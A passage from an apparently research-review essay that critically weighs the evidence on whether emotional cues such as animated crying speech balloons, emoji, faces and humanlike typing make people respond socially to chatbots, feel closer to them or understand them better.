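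This is weak evidence, although the researchers had predicted that experience would matter. Each team condition contained only a handful of experienced students. Those on a team with computers were less influenced by the computer than the others, whereas students in the 1996 experiment were more influenced by a computer teammate. Johnson and Gardner explained the reversal by the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. If both more and less conformity count as social responses, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

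Experts also disagree about what an earlier flattery experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found. Experienced users responded to a computer's flattery much as people respond to flattery from each other, but inexperienced users did not. Johnson and Gardner count this as support for the media equation, while Heyselaar lists the experiment among those that found no effect.

General experience with computers is different from familiarity with one chatbot. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to the same chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy, believability and likability with each conversation. A user could tire of one dull chatbot and still respond warmly to a better one. Individual users could also grow closer to their own chatbots even as society became thoroughly used to the technology.

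### Whether chatbots are different

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots built on large language models because they are still an emerging technology and present more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The first reason will stop applying as people get used to chatbots, but the second could last. The difference in cues is large. The computer in the politeness experiment avoided the word "I" and gave everyone the same scripted feedback, while a modern chatbot can apologise, ask a follow-up question and respond to what the user has just told it.

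Robots also have stronger social cues than a desktop computer, yet people in the robot studies treated them less socially than CASA would suggest. This gives some reason to doubt that stronger cues will make people respond socially to chatbots. But few robots have conversed as well as a modern chatbot, and conversation may matter more than a body. Heyselaar's null result therefore does not show that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots, though they may not continue to do so just because chatbots have stronger cues than desktop computers.

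More humanlike language could also weaken some responses. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that people copy a computer's sentence structures more than another person's, apparently because they think the computer has trouble understanding them. They would not have that reason with a fluent chatbot. Users who adopt a chatbot's phrasing may be simplifying for a limited machine rather than treating it as a companion, so researchers need to find out why users do this before calling it social.

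Several recent studies of chatbots and other AI systems use CASA without testing its central claim. Dregger and colleagues, for example, state that CASA's core assumption remains valid and cite *CASA in Action*, a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues. According to a summary of that study by the vendor OwnYourAI, also titled *CASA in Action*, the researchers used text mining and surveys to examine AI agents in home fitness. They linked features such as humanness and sociability to users' trust, and trust to active engagement. Such data can show that people who find a fitness coach humanlike also tend to trust it, but testing whether people apply the same social rules to the coach as to a human trainer would require an experiment comparing the two.

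Dregger and colleagues ran their own experiments, in which 395 people judged text-based chatbots with different personalities. Users were less satisfied with a chatbot that had an aggressive sense of humour, for instance, and felt a weaker sense of social presence. This shows that users react to how a chatbot expresses itself, but it is less clear that they were applying social rules, since people might also dislike insulting jokes in a printed manual.

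Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, came closer to testing movement as a social cue. Their 48 participants wrote with an AI editor that made suggestions as they worked. In one version the suggestions appeared all at once, while in another a cursor moved to the right place, highlighted the text and typed the change one character at a time. The moving cursor helped participants understand what the editor was trying to do, but it also created an unpleasant social impression, making some feel watched. The cursor displayed no emotion, however. It also slowed the suggestions down, so the movement may not explain the whole effect.

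A closer test of CASA would repeat the politeness experiment with a chatbot. After a conversation, the chatbot would ask half the users to rate it, and an independent researcher would ask the other half the same questions on a separate form. The researchers would have to convince this second group that neither the chatbot nor its maker would see their answers, or the cloud problem would return. If they also gave half of each group an animated version, they could see whether a crying balloon made users more reluctant to criticise the chatbot directly.

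### From a single session to a bond

All four classic experiments measured responses during or just after one session, which took about 50 minutes in the teammate experiment. The experimenters recorded ratings, moods and changes in rankings. Participants had no time to become attached to the computer, and none had to go without it afterwards.

In the teammate experiment, Nass and colleagues included a question about dependence on the computer's suggestions. It was one of eight items measuring openness to influence, alongside trust in the computer's information and acceptance of its advice. This is reliance in the ordinary sense, and a student could rely heavily on a computer's advice about salt tablets without being emotionally dependent on the computer.

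Politeness is an even poorer guide to emotional dependence. People are often more polite to strangers than to those closest to them, so a user might become blunter with a chatbot as she grew more attached to it. We therefore can't infer whether people will become dependent on chatbots from either the original finding of politeness or Heyselaar's failure to find it.

The flattery experiment comes somewhat closer, because it measured how people felt and how highly they regarded the computer. Johnson and Gardner describe a 1999 experiment by Klein, Moon and colleagues that also comes closer. In it, frustrated people felt better after a computer gave them sincere, non-judgmental feedback. If people become dependent on chatbots because chatbots comfort them, the dependence could begin with an exchange like this. But we can't tell from one comforting exchange whether a person will seek another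 or be distressed when she can't have one.

These experiments suggest that a crying balloon might change how users rate a chatbot or how readily they take its advice during a first session, even if they know the tears are artificial. None of the four classic experiments varied movement or a display of emotion, so they do not show how large the change would be or whether it would be favourable. They also suggest that keeping the balloon still would not be enough to prevent social responses, since a computer with only text could produce them.

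## Experiments that add emotional cues to a chatbot

An and colleagues ran three experiments on their animated balloons, testing whether people could recognise the emotions, how the balloons changed a chat with a friend, and how they changed a chat with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot experiment used the same words in both versions, so it is the closest so far to a direct comparison between a balloon that weeps and one that stays still.

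### Making the balloons and recognising the emotions

An and colleagues began the design work with 336 animations from websites where designers post their work. They discarded those in which a word or a still face conveyed the emotion and the movement added little, such as a slow-moving angry emoji. They had planned to include disgust but found too few examples. Designers on the team then coded each remaining animation for the main object's movement, the decorative effects and the timing. Timing can distinguish two emotions that share a movement. For example, a fearful jump tends to happen once and suddenly, unlike a joyful one.

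The team applied these patterns to a plain rounded rectangle and showed drafts to three professional animators. Their suggestions included making an angry balloon spit fire instead of steam. In the fast-moving designs, the text stays still or moves less than the balloon so people can read it.

In *Affective Affordance of Message Balloon Animations*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first reported how well people recognised the emotion each balloon was meant to convey. Forty people saw all thirty balloons in random order, filled with pseudo-Latin so that the words gave no clue to the emotion. For each balloon, they chose the emotion the sender seemed to be conveying from the six emotions and "other". More than half chose the intended emotion for 24 of the 30 balloons, and at least 65 per cent did so for 20 of them. Random guessing among seven options would be right about 14 per cent of the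 time.

Most people recognised every design for joy and surprise, but for sadness they recognised only the three of five designs that depict crying. The other two show a balloon melting and a balloon lying down, and as many people took the one lying down for calm as for sad. A drooping balloon may therefore be too ambiguous to convey sadness without help from the words. Even for the crying balloons, it isn't clear how much the movement mattered, because An and colleagues did not test a still balloon with teardrops drawn on it, which might have been just as easy to recognise.

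Participants also knew from the question that the sender had an emotion to identify. Their answers show that people can read these cues when asked, but not whether they would notice the cues unprompted or attribute the emotion to software.

### Closeness to an imagined friend

In the messaging experiment, 72 people imagined chatting with someone from their phone's contacts and then watched a scripted conversation about that person's holiday. Half saw animated balloons on nine of the thirteen messages, and the rest saw only still ones. People who saw the animation rated the conversation as emotionally richer (5.25 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and could picture their partner's reactions more easily (5.58 against 4.17). They did not find their partner significantly easier to understand than the other group did.

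Participants also felt closer to the partner with animation. Their average score on the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which asks people to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best depicts a relationship, was 4.50 with animation and 3.53 without it. This is the only measure of closeness in the research on these balloons, and An and colleagues asked it about an imagined human being, not the chatbot.

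There is good reason to doubt that the result would carry over to chatbots. A friend who sends an animated balloon has chosen it, so the recipient can learn something about the friend from the choice. One interviewee said that added emotional expression would make him seem to value "our conversation a lot". For customer-service chatbots, An and colleagues envisage software that applies the animations automatically, so a user who thinks about it has no grounds for feeling valued. But on the CASA account, users often don't think about it. The circles would have been a simple way to test whether the result carries over.

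### The customer-service chatbot

Seventy people took part in the chatbot experiment, 35 in each group. They watched an 83-second mock-up of a scripted conversation. A customer asks how to return a product, and the chatbot explains the steps but apologises that it can't carry them out for her. It then looks up her purchases and warns that she has exceeded her monthly budget. In the animated version, thirteen of the chatbot's sixteen balloons moved. The movements showed joy when it greeted her, calmness while it searched, sadness when it apologised, and fear when it could not help or found the overspending.

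Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on sixteen statements. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the animation had no effect.

| Rating of the chatbot | Animated | Still | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.69 | 3.80 | .002 |
| Fun to interact with | 4.31 | 3.54 | .018 |
| Seemed like a human with its own emotions | 4.40 | 3.60 | .023 |
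| Could express its emotion | 4.34 | 3.29 | .003 |
| Sympathetic and warm | 4.54 | 3.38 | .012 |
| Extraverted and enthusiastic | 5.11 | 4.03 | below .001 |
| Reserved and quiet | 2.63 | 3.54 | .007 |
| Easy to tell it what I would like to do | 4.40 | 4.26 | not significant |
| Explained gracefully that it could not help | 4.45 | 4.25 | not significant |

The average response to the statement about the chatbot having its own emotions moved from mild disagreement, slightly below the midpoint of the scale, to mild agreement, slightly above it. Mild agreement is weaker than believing that the chatbot was upset.

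An and colleagues predicted that animation would not affect the chatbot's verbal communication, and they detected no difference. But with a sample this size, they could easily have missed a modest difference, and their two questions were poorly suited to detecting one. The script supplied the customer's side of the conversation, so participants rated how easy it was to tell the chatbot something they had not told it themselves. Neither question tested whether participants had understood the chatbot's messages.

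The interviews suggest why people liked the animated version. An and colleagues interviewed ten people from the group that used it and showed them the still version for comparison. One said, "It was crying when it cannot help, and I felt sorry for it". Another thought it was cute and wanted to excuse it for failing. Others said that the calm animations made waiting less boring, or that the chatbot seemed like a young, inexperienced but enthusiastic employee. Pity, amusement and relief from boredom are different reasons for liking a chatbot, and the ratings don't show which ones mattered. The chatbot also displayed five emotions within a minute and a half, so people may have liked it more for its cheerful greeting than for its crying.

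Movement alone could account for part of the effect. One participant said, "Because it is in motion, it feels like a real person." The still version lacked both movement and emotion. An and colleagues could have separated the effects of the two by including a third version whose balloons moved just as much but expressed no emotion, or expressed joy during the apology.

Another difficulty is that the participants had probably never seen a customer-service chatbot cry before, and the animations appeared about every six seconds on average. They were probably close to their most fun in a first encounter like this. An and colleagues call for longer tests in working applications.

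Testing sixteen outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If the animation had no effect and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 56 per cent. An and colleagues report no correction for this. However, seven of the sixteen ratings came out significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so the animation very probably had some effect. A strict correction would require a p-value of about .003 for each rating. Enthusiasm and likeability meet that threshold, the ability to express emotion is borderline, and warmth and humanlike emotions fall short. This correction is too severe for ratings that overlap as much as these do, but the findings about warmth and humanlike emotions still need to be replicated.

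### How small an effect an experiment can detect

The size of the groups limits what a failure to find a difference can mean. Let d be the true difference between two groups in standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must reach to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for results to reach significance four times out of five, and the 2 appears because chance affects the averages of both groups. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 393 people per group.

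With 35 people per group, An and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.67 standard deviations or more. They would have detected a true difference of 0.5 only a little more than half the time, and a difference of 0.2 about one time in eight. The p-value for likeability implies a difference of roughly 0.75, which is probably an overestimate, as in the original politeness experiment. Their experiment was large enough to detect a strong effect on first impressions, but not the weaker effects expected at later steps between a cue and dependence.

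In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance that they needed at least 90 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between groups. They then randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the others did, although no chatbot had been changed. A company's advertising might therefore lead people to attribute feelings to its chatbot whether or not the balloons move.

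### Emotional words, names and emoji

Among the cues tested in larger experiments, emoji are the closest to an animated balloon. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested emoji separately from two other cues that designers often combine with them. Their 244 participants labelled twenty pictures together with a chatbot, which labelled the first twelve correctly and the last eight incorrectly. The chatbot then apologised, blamed its errors on dust, poor cooling and long hours, and promised to do better.

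Li and colleagues varied three cues and used every combination of them. Half of the participants saw a chatbot called Jamie with a human silhouette as its picture, and the rest saw one called AI-Bot-002 with a picture of a robot. The chatbot expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness in words to half of the participants, and gave the others a factual account of the same problems. It also used emoji with half of them. Each cue was therefore tested by comparing two groups of about 122 people, which was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

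The chatbot's wording had the largest effect. Participants who read the emotional version rated their sympathy and tenderness towards the chatbot at 4.77 out of 7, against 3.26 for the factual version. They were also more willing to help it in future (4.11 against 3.76 out of 5). The name and picture raised empathy less. Emoji had no detected effect on empathy or willingness to help. The estimate for sympathy was slightly positive, though, and the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from zero to nearly half a standard deviation.

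Emoji did change what people wrote. Two raters scored how comforting each participant's messages were, from 1 to 9, and emoji raised the scores about as much as emotional wording did. Li and colleagues suggest that emoji may set off a social script without the user's awareness, while a question about future help makes people stop and think. CASA describes this kind of automatic response. A simpler possibility is that the emoji made it clear the chatbot was presenting itself as sad, and people replied accordingly. One participant who saw emoji but no emotional wording wanted to make the chatbot feel better, but also wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions".

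People offered little comfort. Li and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the scores, and their averages correspond to about 3.0 with emoji and 2.2 without on the original scale. Messages that score 3 or below offer no emotional support, so the increase mostly reflects people being less dismissive. The average reached the range for limited sympathy, at about 4.4, only when the chatbot had all three cues.

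Li and colleagues read this last result as a possible tipping point, beyond which cues have a disproportionate effect. Their averages don't neatly fit either the threshold or the graded reading of CASA. Any single cue raised comforting by about the same amount, as expected if a minimal cue is enough. Giving Jamie emoji as well added nothing, but adding emoji to emotional wording seemed to help, and the full set of cues produced the highest score. With about 30 people for each combination, much of this pattern could be noise, and the statistical test for it fell just short of significance (p = .056).

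Other experiments also suggest that a chatbot's words have more effect than its pictures. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), which varied similar features in chatbots that support decisions, reports that humanlike writing clearly made the chatbot seem more human. A photograph of a person had a borderline effect, and a human name on its own had none. An animated balloon may therefore add little to a chatbot that already says it is sorry.

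Larger samples tend to give smaller estimates. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries. The most humanlike chatbot scored 0.39 points higher for being "humanlike" than the least humanlike one. The effect was positive in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in every country. The design made no significant difference to whether people thought the chatbot was conscious. The researchers changed several features at once, not just animation, but the result is a reason not to treat a 0.8-point difference among 70 young acquaintances of a research team as typical.

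Empathy for a chatbot may also not extend to other people. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 60 people talk with either a robot or a voice chatbot about a fictional woman in need. The robot or chatbot spoke in an empathetic or a neutral tone. Neither the robot's body nor the tone changed how many hours people were willing to volunteer for her. However, with about 30 people per comparison group, the study would have missed effects much smaller than 0.7 standard deviations.

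### Typing that looks human

A chatbot can also move in a humanlike way without showing emotion. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built one chatbot that paused as it typed and another that also went back to correct itself. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, people rated the self-correcting chatbot 2.9, a version that typed quickly and smoothly 2.5, and the one that only paused 1.7, which some people called robotic. The researchers recruited 20 people but could analyse data from only 11, and the differences were not significant.

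The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, and a fake waiting room encouraged them to think it might be a person. The experiment is therefore a poor test of CASA, which is about how people respond to what they know is a machine, but it does show how humanlike movement can backfire. Hesitation made one chatbot seem slow, and a participant found the self-correcting one "creepy", much as some of Yin and colleagues' participants felt watched by a moving cursor. Tears on a balloon could also annoy users, for instance by delaying a message they were impatient to read.

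### Faces that move

Lombard and Xu's ranking implies that a moving face should be a stronger cue than a moving balloon. Research on embodied agents, programs with an on-screen or physical body, gives this some support. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review, describes a 2013 experiment by Lisetti and colleagues in which people strongly preferred a virtual counsellor with an empathic face to a neutral one or to plain text. It also describes a 2019 study of an agent called M-Path, in which facial expressions alone made the agent seem to share a person's feelings, and emotional language did not significantly add to this. Li and colleagues found almost the reverse for emoji and words, but they asked people how much empathy they felt for the chatbot, whereas participants in the M-Path study were asked how much empathy the agent showed.

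Fuller movement can also make an emotion look stronger. In *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism* (2025), viewers judged a virtual woman's emotions to be more intense when her face was fully animated than when it was only slightly animated. She was not a chatbot, and viewers did not talk with her.

The results are less encouraging when researchers give a chatbot a face. Van Driel (2024), in *More Human, Less Bot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, came closest to isolating the effect of animation. He showed 73 people a recorded chat about damaged sunglasses with a customer-service chatbot that had a faceless icon, a still human face, or a face that smiled and frowned to suit the conversation. The three versions did not differ significantly in how human, natural, lifelike or professional they seemed, but with about 24 people per version, he could reliably detect only differences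 of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. He also notes that his chatbot helped the customer. A display of sadness can have more effect when the chatbot fails, as An and colleagues' did.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a peer-support experiment in which people rated a voice-only agent slightly higher on average than the same agent with a virtual human body. The voice-only agent averaged 7.5 out of 10 for trust and 8.15 for effectiveness, compared with 7.05 and 7.2 for the agent with a body. These figures are descriptive and the gaps may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that adding a body to a language model makes people trust it more.

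*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) tested a companion chatbot with 162 people and found that the type of avatar had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, on social presence or on trust. But people felt more rapport with the chatbot when they had generated an avatar themselves than when they had picked a ready-made one. The effort a user puts into a character may therefore matter more for a bond than the character's appearance.

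Several recent experiments give a language model a moving face but vary something other than the face's movement. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like* compares human, animal and object avatars for a GPT-4 virtual doctor whose mouth movements match its speech. *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) compares a neutral virtual human with one that uses empathic dialogue and another that also takes account of the user's facial expressions. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (2026) notes that relatively little research has isolated the effect of facial expression intensity in agents that converse autonomously.

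*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, November 2026) describes a tool for closing part of this gap. The tool, Deskmate, adds an avatar to a commercial voice chatbot without changing the service itself. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one, or the same one with a mouth that moves as the chatbot speaks. Hamada and Gu have not yet measured how the avatar affects users. Deskmate chooses the avatar's expression based on simple properties of the sound, such as loudness, and does not process the words, so it is better suited to testing the effects of a moving body than of a face that looks sad at the right moment.

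Hamada and Gu explain that every such experiment has to choose between a live conversation and a fixed script. In a live conversation, people may speak differently to a chatbot with a face, and it will then answer differently, so the comparison measures the avatar's total effect, including its effect on the conversation. A fixed script like An and colleagues' isolates the direct effect of the display, but a participant who feels sorry for the chatbot cannot console it and be thanked. A bond could begin with such exchanges. Novelty probably makes the effect of animation look too large in a short experiment, but the script may hide part of the effect it would have in real use.

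### Wanting to use the chatbot again

A few of these studies briefly address whether emotional cues lead people to use a chatbot more, which would be a step toward dependence. Van Driel found that people who saw the changing face were more willing to use the chatbot again for a similar problem. This finding comes from a statistical model with sixteen explanatory variables, fitted to data from 73 people, and the changing face had no significant effect in his models of satisfaction and trust.

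The model also adjusts for how human and natural participants thought the chatbot was, which they reported after watching the video. Hamada and Gu warn against adjustments like this. If the changing face altered those impressions, people in different groups who reported equal impressions are no longer comparable, and the benefit of random assignment is lost. Even if the result holds, willingness to use the chatbot again for a problem like broken sunglasses shows reliance on a service rather than emotional dependence.

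*“Emotional chatbots” create trust* (FHWien der WKW, 2024) summarises an experiment in which researchers at that Viennese university and a Finnish colleague added short positive phrases and emoji to the replies of a chatbot built for practical tasks. People trusted the emotional version more, were more satisfied with it and had longer interactions with it. The researchers added the phrases and emoji together, so the emoji may have had no effect of their own. Longer interactions with a practical chatbot are also hard to interpret, because pleasantries take time to read and answer. Zhou and Hu's participants also spent longer with the self-correcting chatbot than with the one that only hesitated (239 seconds against 162), but some of that time went on the chatbot's typing.

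The only evidence about further use of chatbots with animated balloons comes from interviews. One participant told An and colleagues that the experience was fun and they would like to chat with the bot for longer. Nobody had the chance to do so, and the researchers did not ask how anyone would feel if the chatbot were no longer available.

The experiments therefore support the early steps fairly well. People can recognise an animated emotion, and in a first encounter they like a chatbot more when it shows one. The evidence that they attribute feelings to it is weaker, and the animation experiments provide no evidence that they feel close to it. An and colleagues and Li and colleagues found, in different ways, that people may feel sorry for a chatbot that seems unhappy.

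Pity for a chatbot could lead to dependence in a way that the usual account leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that a companion chatbot might express sadness so that users can enjoy comforting it, and they cite research in which helping a robot or chatbot made people happier. A lonely person might come to value being needed as much as being comforted, and might then find it hard to leave a chatbot that cries. However, participants in Li and colleagues' experiment spent about twenty minutes on the whole study, and most offered the chatbot very little comfort.

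## Whether emotional cues help users understand

A user can feel sorry for a crying chatbot without understanding its message any better. Suppose the chatbot writes "The letter is gone" in a drooping speech balloon. The droop might help the user understand the content of the message (she will have to write the letter again), the emotion the designer wanted to convey (such as regret), or the state of the system (whether the chatbot is still searching, is unsure, or can do nothing more). A cue could help with one of these but not the others.

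### The content of a message

In their messaging experiment, An and colleagues did not find that animated balloons made a friend significantly easier to understand, but they asked for ratings and did not test comprehension. Education researchers do test it, by adding a pedagogical agent (an on-screen character that guides the learner) to a lesson and then giving the learner a test. Some questions measure retention (how much the learner remembers), and others measure transfer (whether the learner can apply the lesson to a new problem).

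In *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2021) combined such experiments and found benefits of 0.45 standard deviations for transfer and 0.23 for retention. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents*, a meta-analysis of 32 results from 2,104 learners, found an overall benefit of 0.20. With an effect of that size, the average learner with an agent would do better than about 58 per cent of those without one.

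An agent can help just by directing attention to the right part of a diagram, so these figures don't isolate the effect of emotion. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Can affective pedagogical agent facilitate multimedia learning?*, reviewed research on agents that display emotion. The average effect was 0.32 on comprehension, 0.18 on retention and 0.14 on transfer, compared with 0.52 on intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn for its own sake. They consider the effect on learning weak and inconsistent, but are more confident that a cheerful agent makes learners happier and more motivated.

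Lessons can also display emotion without an agent, through pleasant colours and shapes or faces drawn on the objects in a diagram. Meta-analyses of this "emotional design" have found average gains of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations in retention and transfer. Their estimates of its effect on learners' mood range from 0.09 to 0.64, so it isn't clear that the materials have to make people happy to help them learn.

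These gains may not carry over to a chatbot's apology. A student with a cheerful tutor may work harder for a whole lesson and so learn more, but a short sentence like "The letter is gone" takes little effort to understand. An emotional cue seems more likely to help with a long explanation that the user is tempted to skim.

Movement may also add little to how much an agent helps. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents* found that most characteristics of the agents, including movement, voice and nonverbal communication, made no detectable difference to their benefit. The researchers say that CASA predicts this result, but their claim assumes the threshold reading of the theory. Two-dimensional agents also tended to help more than three-dimensional ones (0.38 against 0.11), perhaps because unnecessary detail competes with the lesson for attention. With only 32 results to divide among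 so many features, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of movement. Still, these findings give designers little reason to assume that an animated emotional cue will make an explanation clearer.

### The emotion a sender wants to convey

There is better evidence that emotional cues help users recognize a sender's emotion, which people have long used emoji to convey. *The Evolution of Emojis for Sharing Emotions* (Chiang and Gomez-Zara, 2024), a review of 42 papers, cites evidence that emoji make messages less ambiguous and change how emotionally intense those messages seem.

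In *EmoBalloon*, Aoki, Chujo and colleagues (2022) tested understanding directly by comparing how emotionally intense the sender and the receiver each thought a message was. They studied speech balloons in Japanese comics, then built software that draws a balloon to match a message's emotional intensity, with an explosive outline for excitement. The balloons narrowed the gap more than emoticons did. However, a furious message and an overjoyed one can be equally intense, so the reader still needs the words to tell them apart. The balloons convey intensity through shape, which suggests that movement may not be necessary.

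Kim (2016), in *Yo!*, came closer to isolating the effect of movement by animating "Yo", a word with almost no meaning. Eight students, working in pairs, first moved cut-out letters to express six emotions. They repeatedly made the letters flop for disappointment and jump for happiness, but some stretched them to show anger and others to show joy. Twenty people then rated 31 versions of the word on a phone. The type of movement accounted for 46 to 66 per cent of the influence on each rating, and its speed and range accounted for the rest.

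Flopping conveyed disappointment and sadness, so a drooping balloon might convey regret. But expansion suited anger, fear and surprise, and swinging looked happier when it was fast and wide and sadder when it was slow and slight. Movement therefore seems to convey mood and energy better than it conveys a specific emotion. It may also make words harder to read. *Hidden bawls, whispers, and yelps* (2022), which concerns lettering shaped by a speaker's voice, notes that animating the letters brings out the rhythm of speech but may demand more effort from the reader.

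People can also think a display communicates well even when they cannot reliably identify the emotion it shows. In *Textual Affect Communication and Evocation Using Abstract Generative Visuals*, Krcadinac, Jovanovic and colleagues represented emotions in chat messages with abstract animations of colliding particles. Fifty-seven people tried to match the animations to six emotions without seeing any messages, and were right 57 per cent of the time on average. They often confused similar emotions, such as happiness and surprise. Yet when they saw the animations alongside conversations, whose words probably helped them recognise the emotions, they rated the animations 5.7 out of 7 for communicating emotion, about the same as emoticons and cartoon faces.

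The same animations scored 5.96 for stirring viewers' own emotions, above emoticons (4.05) and cartoon faces (3.80). A display can evidently move viewers without conveying an emotion precisely. Researchers who only ask users whether they understood a balloon may therefore overestimate how well users understood it.

### What a partner wants

An emotional display can also help an observer work out what someone wants. For example, negotiators tend to concede to an angry opponent because they infer that the opponent has ambitious goals. *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making* calls this view of emotions the Emotions as Social Information model.

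de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, propose a mechanism. Appraisal theories hold that emotions come from judging events against one's goals. A person feels joy when an event serves her goals, and regret when it obstructs them and she blames herself. An observer can reason backwards:

appraisal: (event, mental state) → emotion

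reverse appraisal: (event, emotion) → mental state

If a balloon droops after the chatbot deletes a letter, a user might infer that the deletion was a mistake and not something she had asked for.

The researchers tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Forty people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. One version of Ethan showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when it defected and the participant cooperated. The other version swapped the two expressions. People cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first version and 24 per cent with the second. Both versions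 used the same expressions and strategy, so the difference came from when Ethan showed each expression. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

In a second experiment, 926 people imagined playing one round and then watched Ethan react. Ethan showed an expression, displayed a sentence such as "I like this outcome", did both, or did neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely Ethan was to cooperate next time.

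| Ethan's reaction | Neither | Face only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after both cooperated | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Regret after both cooperated | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |

Ethan's joy after exploiting the participant made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that participants had already learned as much from his choice as they could from his smile. A written sentence worked about as well as a face, and adding the face to the sentence brought no clear gain. About 60 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a gain of less than half a standard deviation. Even so, if a chatbot has already written that it is sorry and that the loss was its fault, the user probably won't learn much more from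 a drooping balloon.

A droop may also convey the wrong emotion. In another experiment with 1,256 people, participants took Ethan's sadness to mean that the outcome was bad for Ethan, but took regret to mean that Ethan also blamed itself. A chatbot that has lost a letter should accept the blame, and a balloon that only looks sad may not show this.

de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, examined what happens when a partner's displays conflict with its behaviour. Their 321 participants believed that they were playing against other people but in fact played 20 rounds against a program. Some faced a generous partner, which rewarded cooperation and punished defection only mildly. Others faced an extortionist, which cooperated just often enough to make it worthwhile for the participant to continue cooperating.

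Participants cooperated more with the generous partner when it showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both players cooperated, than when it showed competitive ones. The type of display had no detectable effect with the extortionist, whose emotions participants considered less genuine. The difference in this effect between the two partners fell just short of significance in the standard test (p = .068), so displays may have some influence even when they conflict with behaviour. The partner's strategy mattered far more than its expressions.

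A little probability shows why a display sometimes adds nothing. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* treats a partner's choices and expressions as two pieces of evidence that people combine. The same reasoning applies to a user who wants to know whether a chatbot has failed at a task:

odds of failure after seeing the droop = odds before × (chance of a droop if the task failed ÷ chance of a droop if it did not)

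Suppose, using invented numbers, that the balloon droops after 90 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of successes. A user who thought failure and success equally likely would raise her estimate of failure from 50 to 90 per cent after seeing it droop. If she had already read "I've lost your letter" and was 99 per cent sure of failure, her estimate would rise only to about 99.9 per cent. If the balloon drooped equally often after successes and failures, she would learn nothing from it.

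### The state of the system

An emotional cue can inform users about a system only if it changes with the system's state. The chatbot in An and colleagues' experiment showed fear both when it could not help and when it found that the customer had overspent. A customer who noticed only the fear could not have known which of the two had happened.

There is much less evidence on this use of emotional cues than on reading a sender's emotion, and some of it suggests that status signals can backfire. Fischer's *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* describes an experiment in which people taught a robotic wheelchair the names of places in a flat. When someone said "this is the fridge", the wheelchair asked whether this was the right position for opening it. For some participants, it first said "I understood fridge". Those participants heard such a confirmation at most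 three times, but they talked to the wheelchair less and taught it 6 places on average, compared with 10 in the other group.

Fischer thinks that confirming one success made people suspect that the wheelchair often failed to understand. They may also have found the confirmations tedious. The signals were spoken and showed no emotion, but an animated look of concentration could similarly make a simple request seem difficult.

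Fischer sees a better use for emotional signals in conveying real information, such as that a machine's battery is low. The signal can then alert people without interrupting them. A chatbot's balloon could waver when the software estimates that an answer is probably a guess. This might be especially useful because a chatbot can word a guess as fluently as a fact, but none of these experiments tested it. A plain label might work just as well. Yin and colleagues' moving cursor aided understanding without displaying emotion.

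### Displays that are easy to read but misleading

A person can send an animated balloon to report a feeling. Some systems try to detect and show the sender's feelings automatically. In a Japanese paper, Omata, Naito and Imamiya (2008) changed a chat balloon's shape according to the sender's skin conductance and its colour according to activity in the sender's facial muscles. *Speejis* (2025) presents software that detects emotion in a voice message and adds matching emoji. The software improved users' experience, but they found the system somewhat less dependable.

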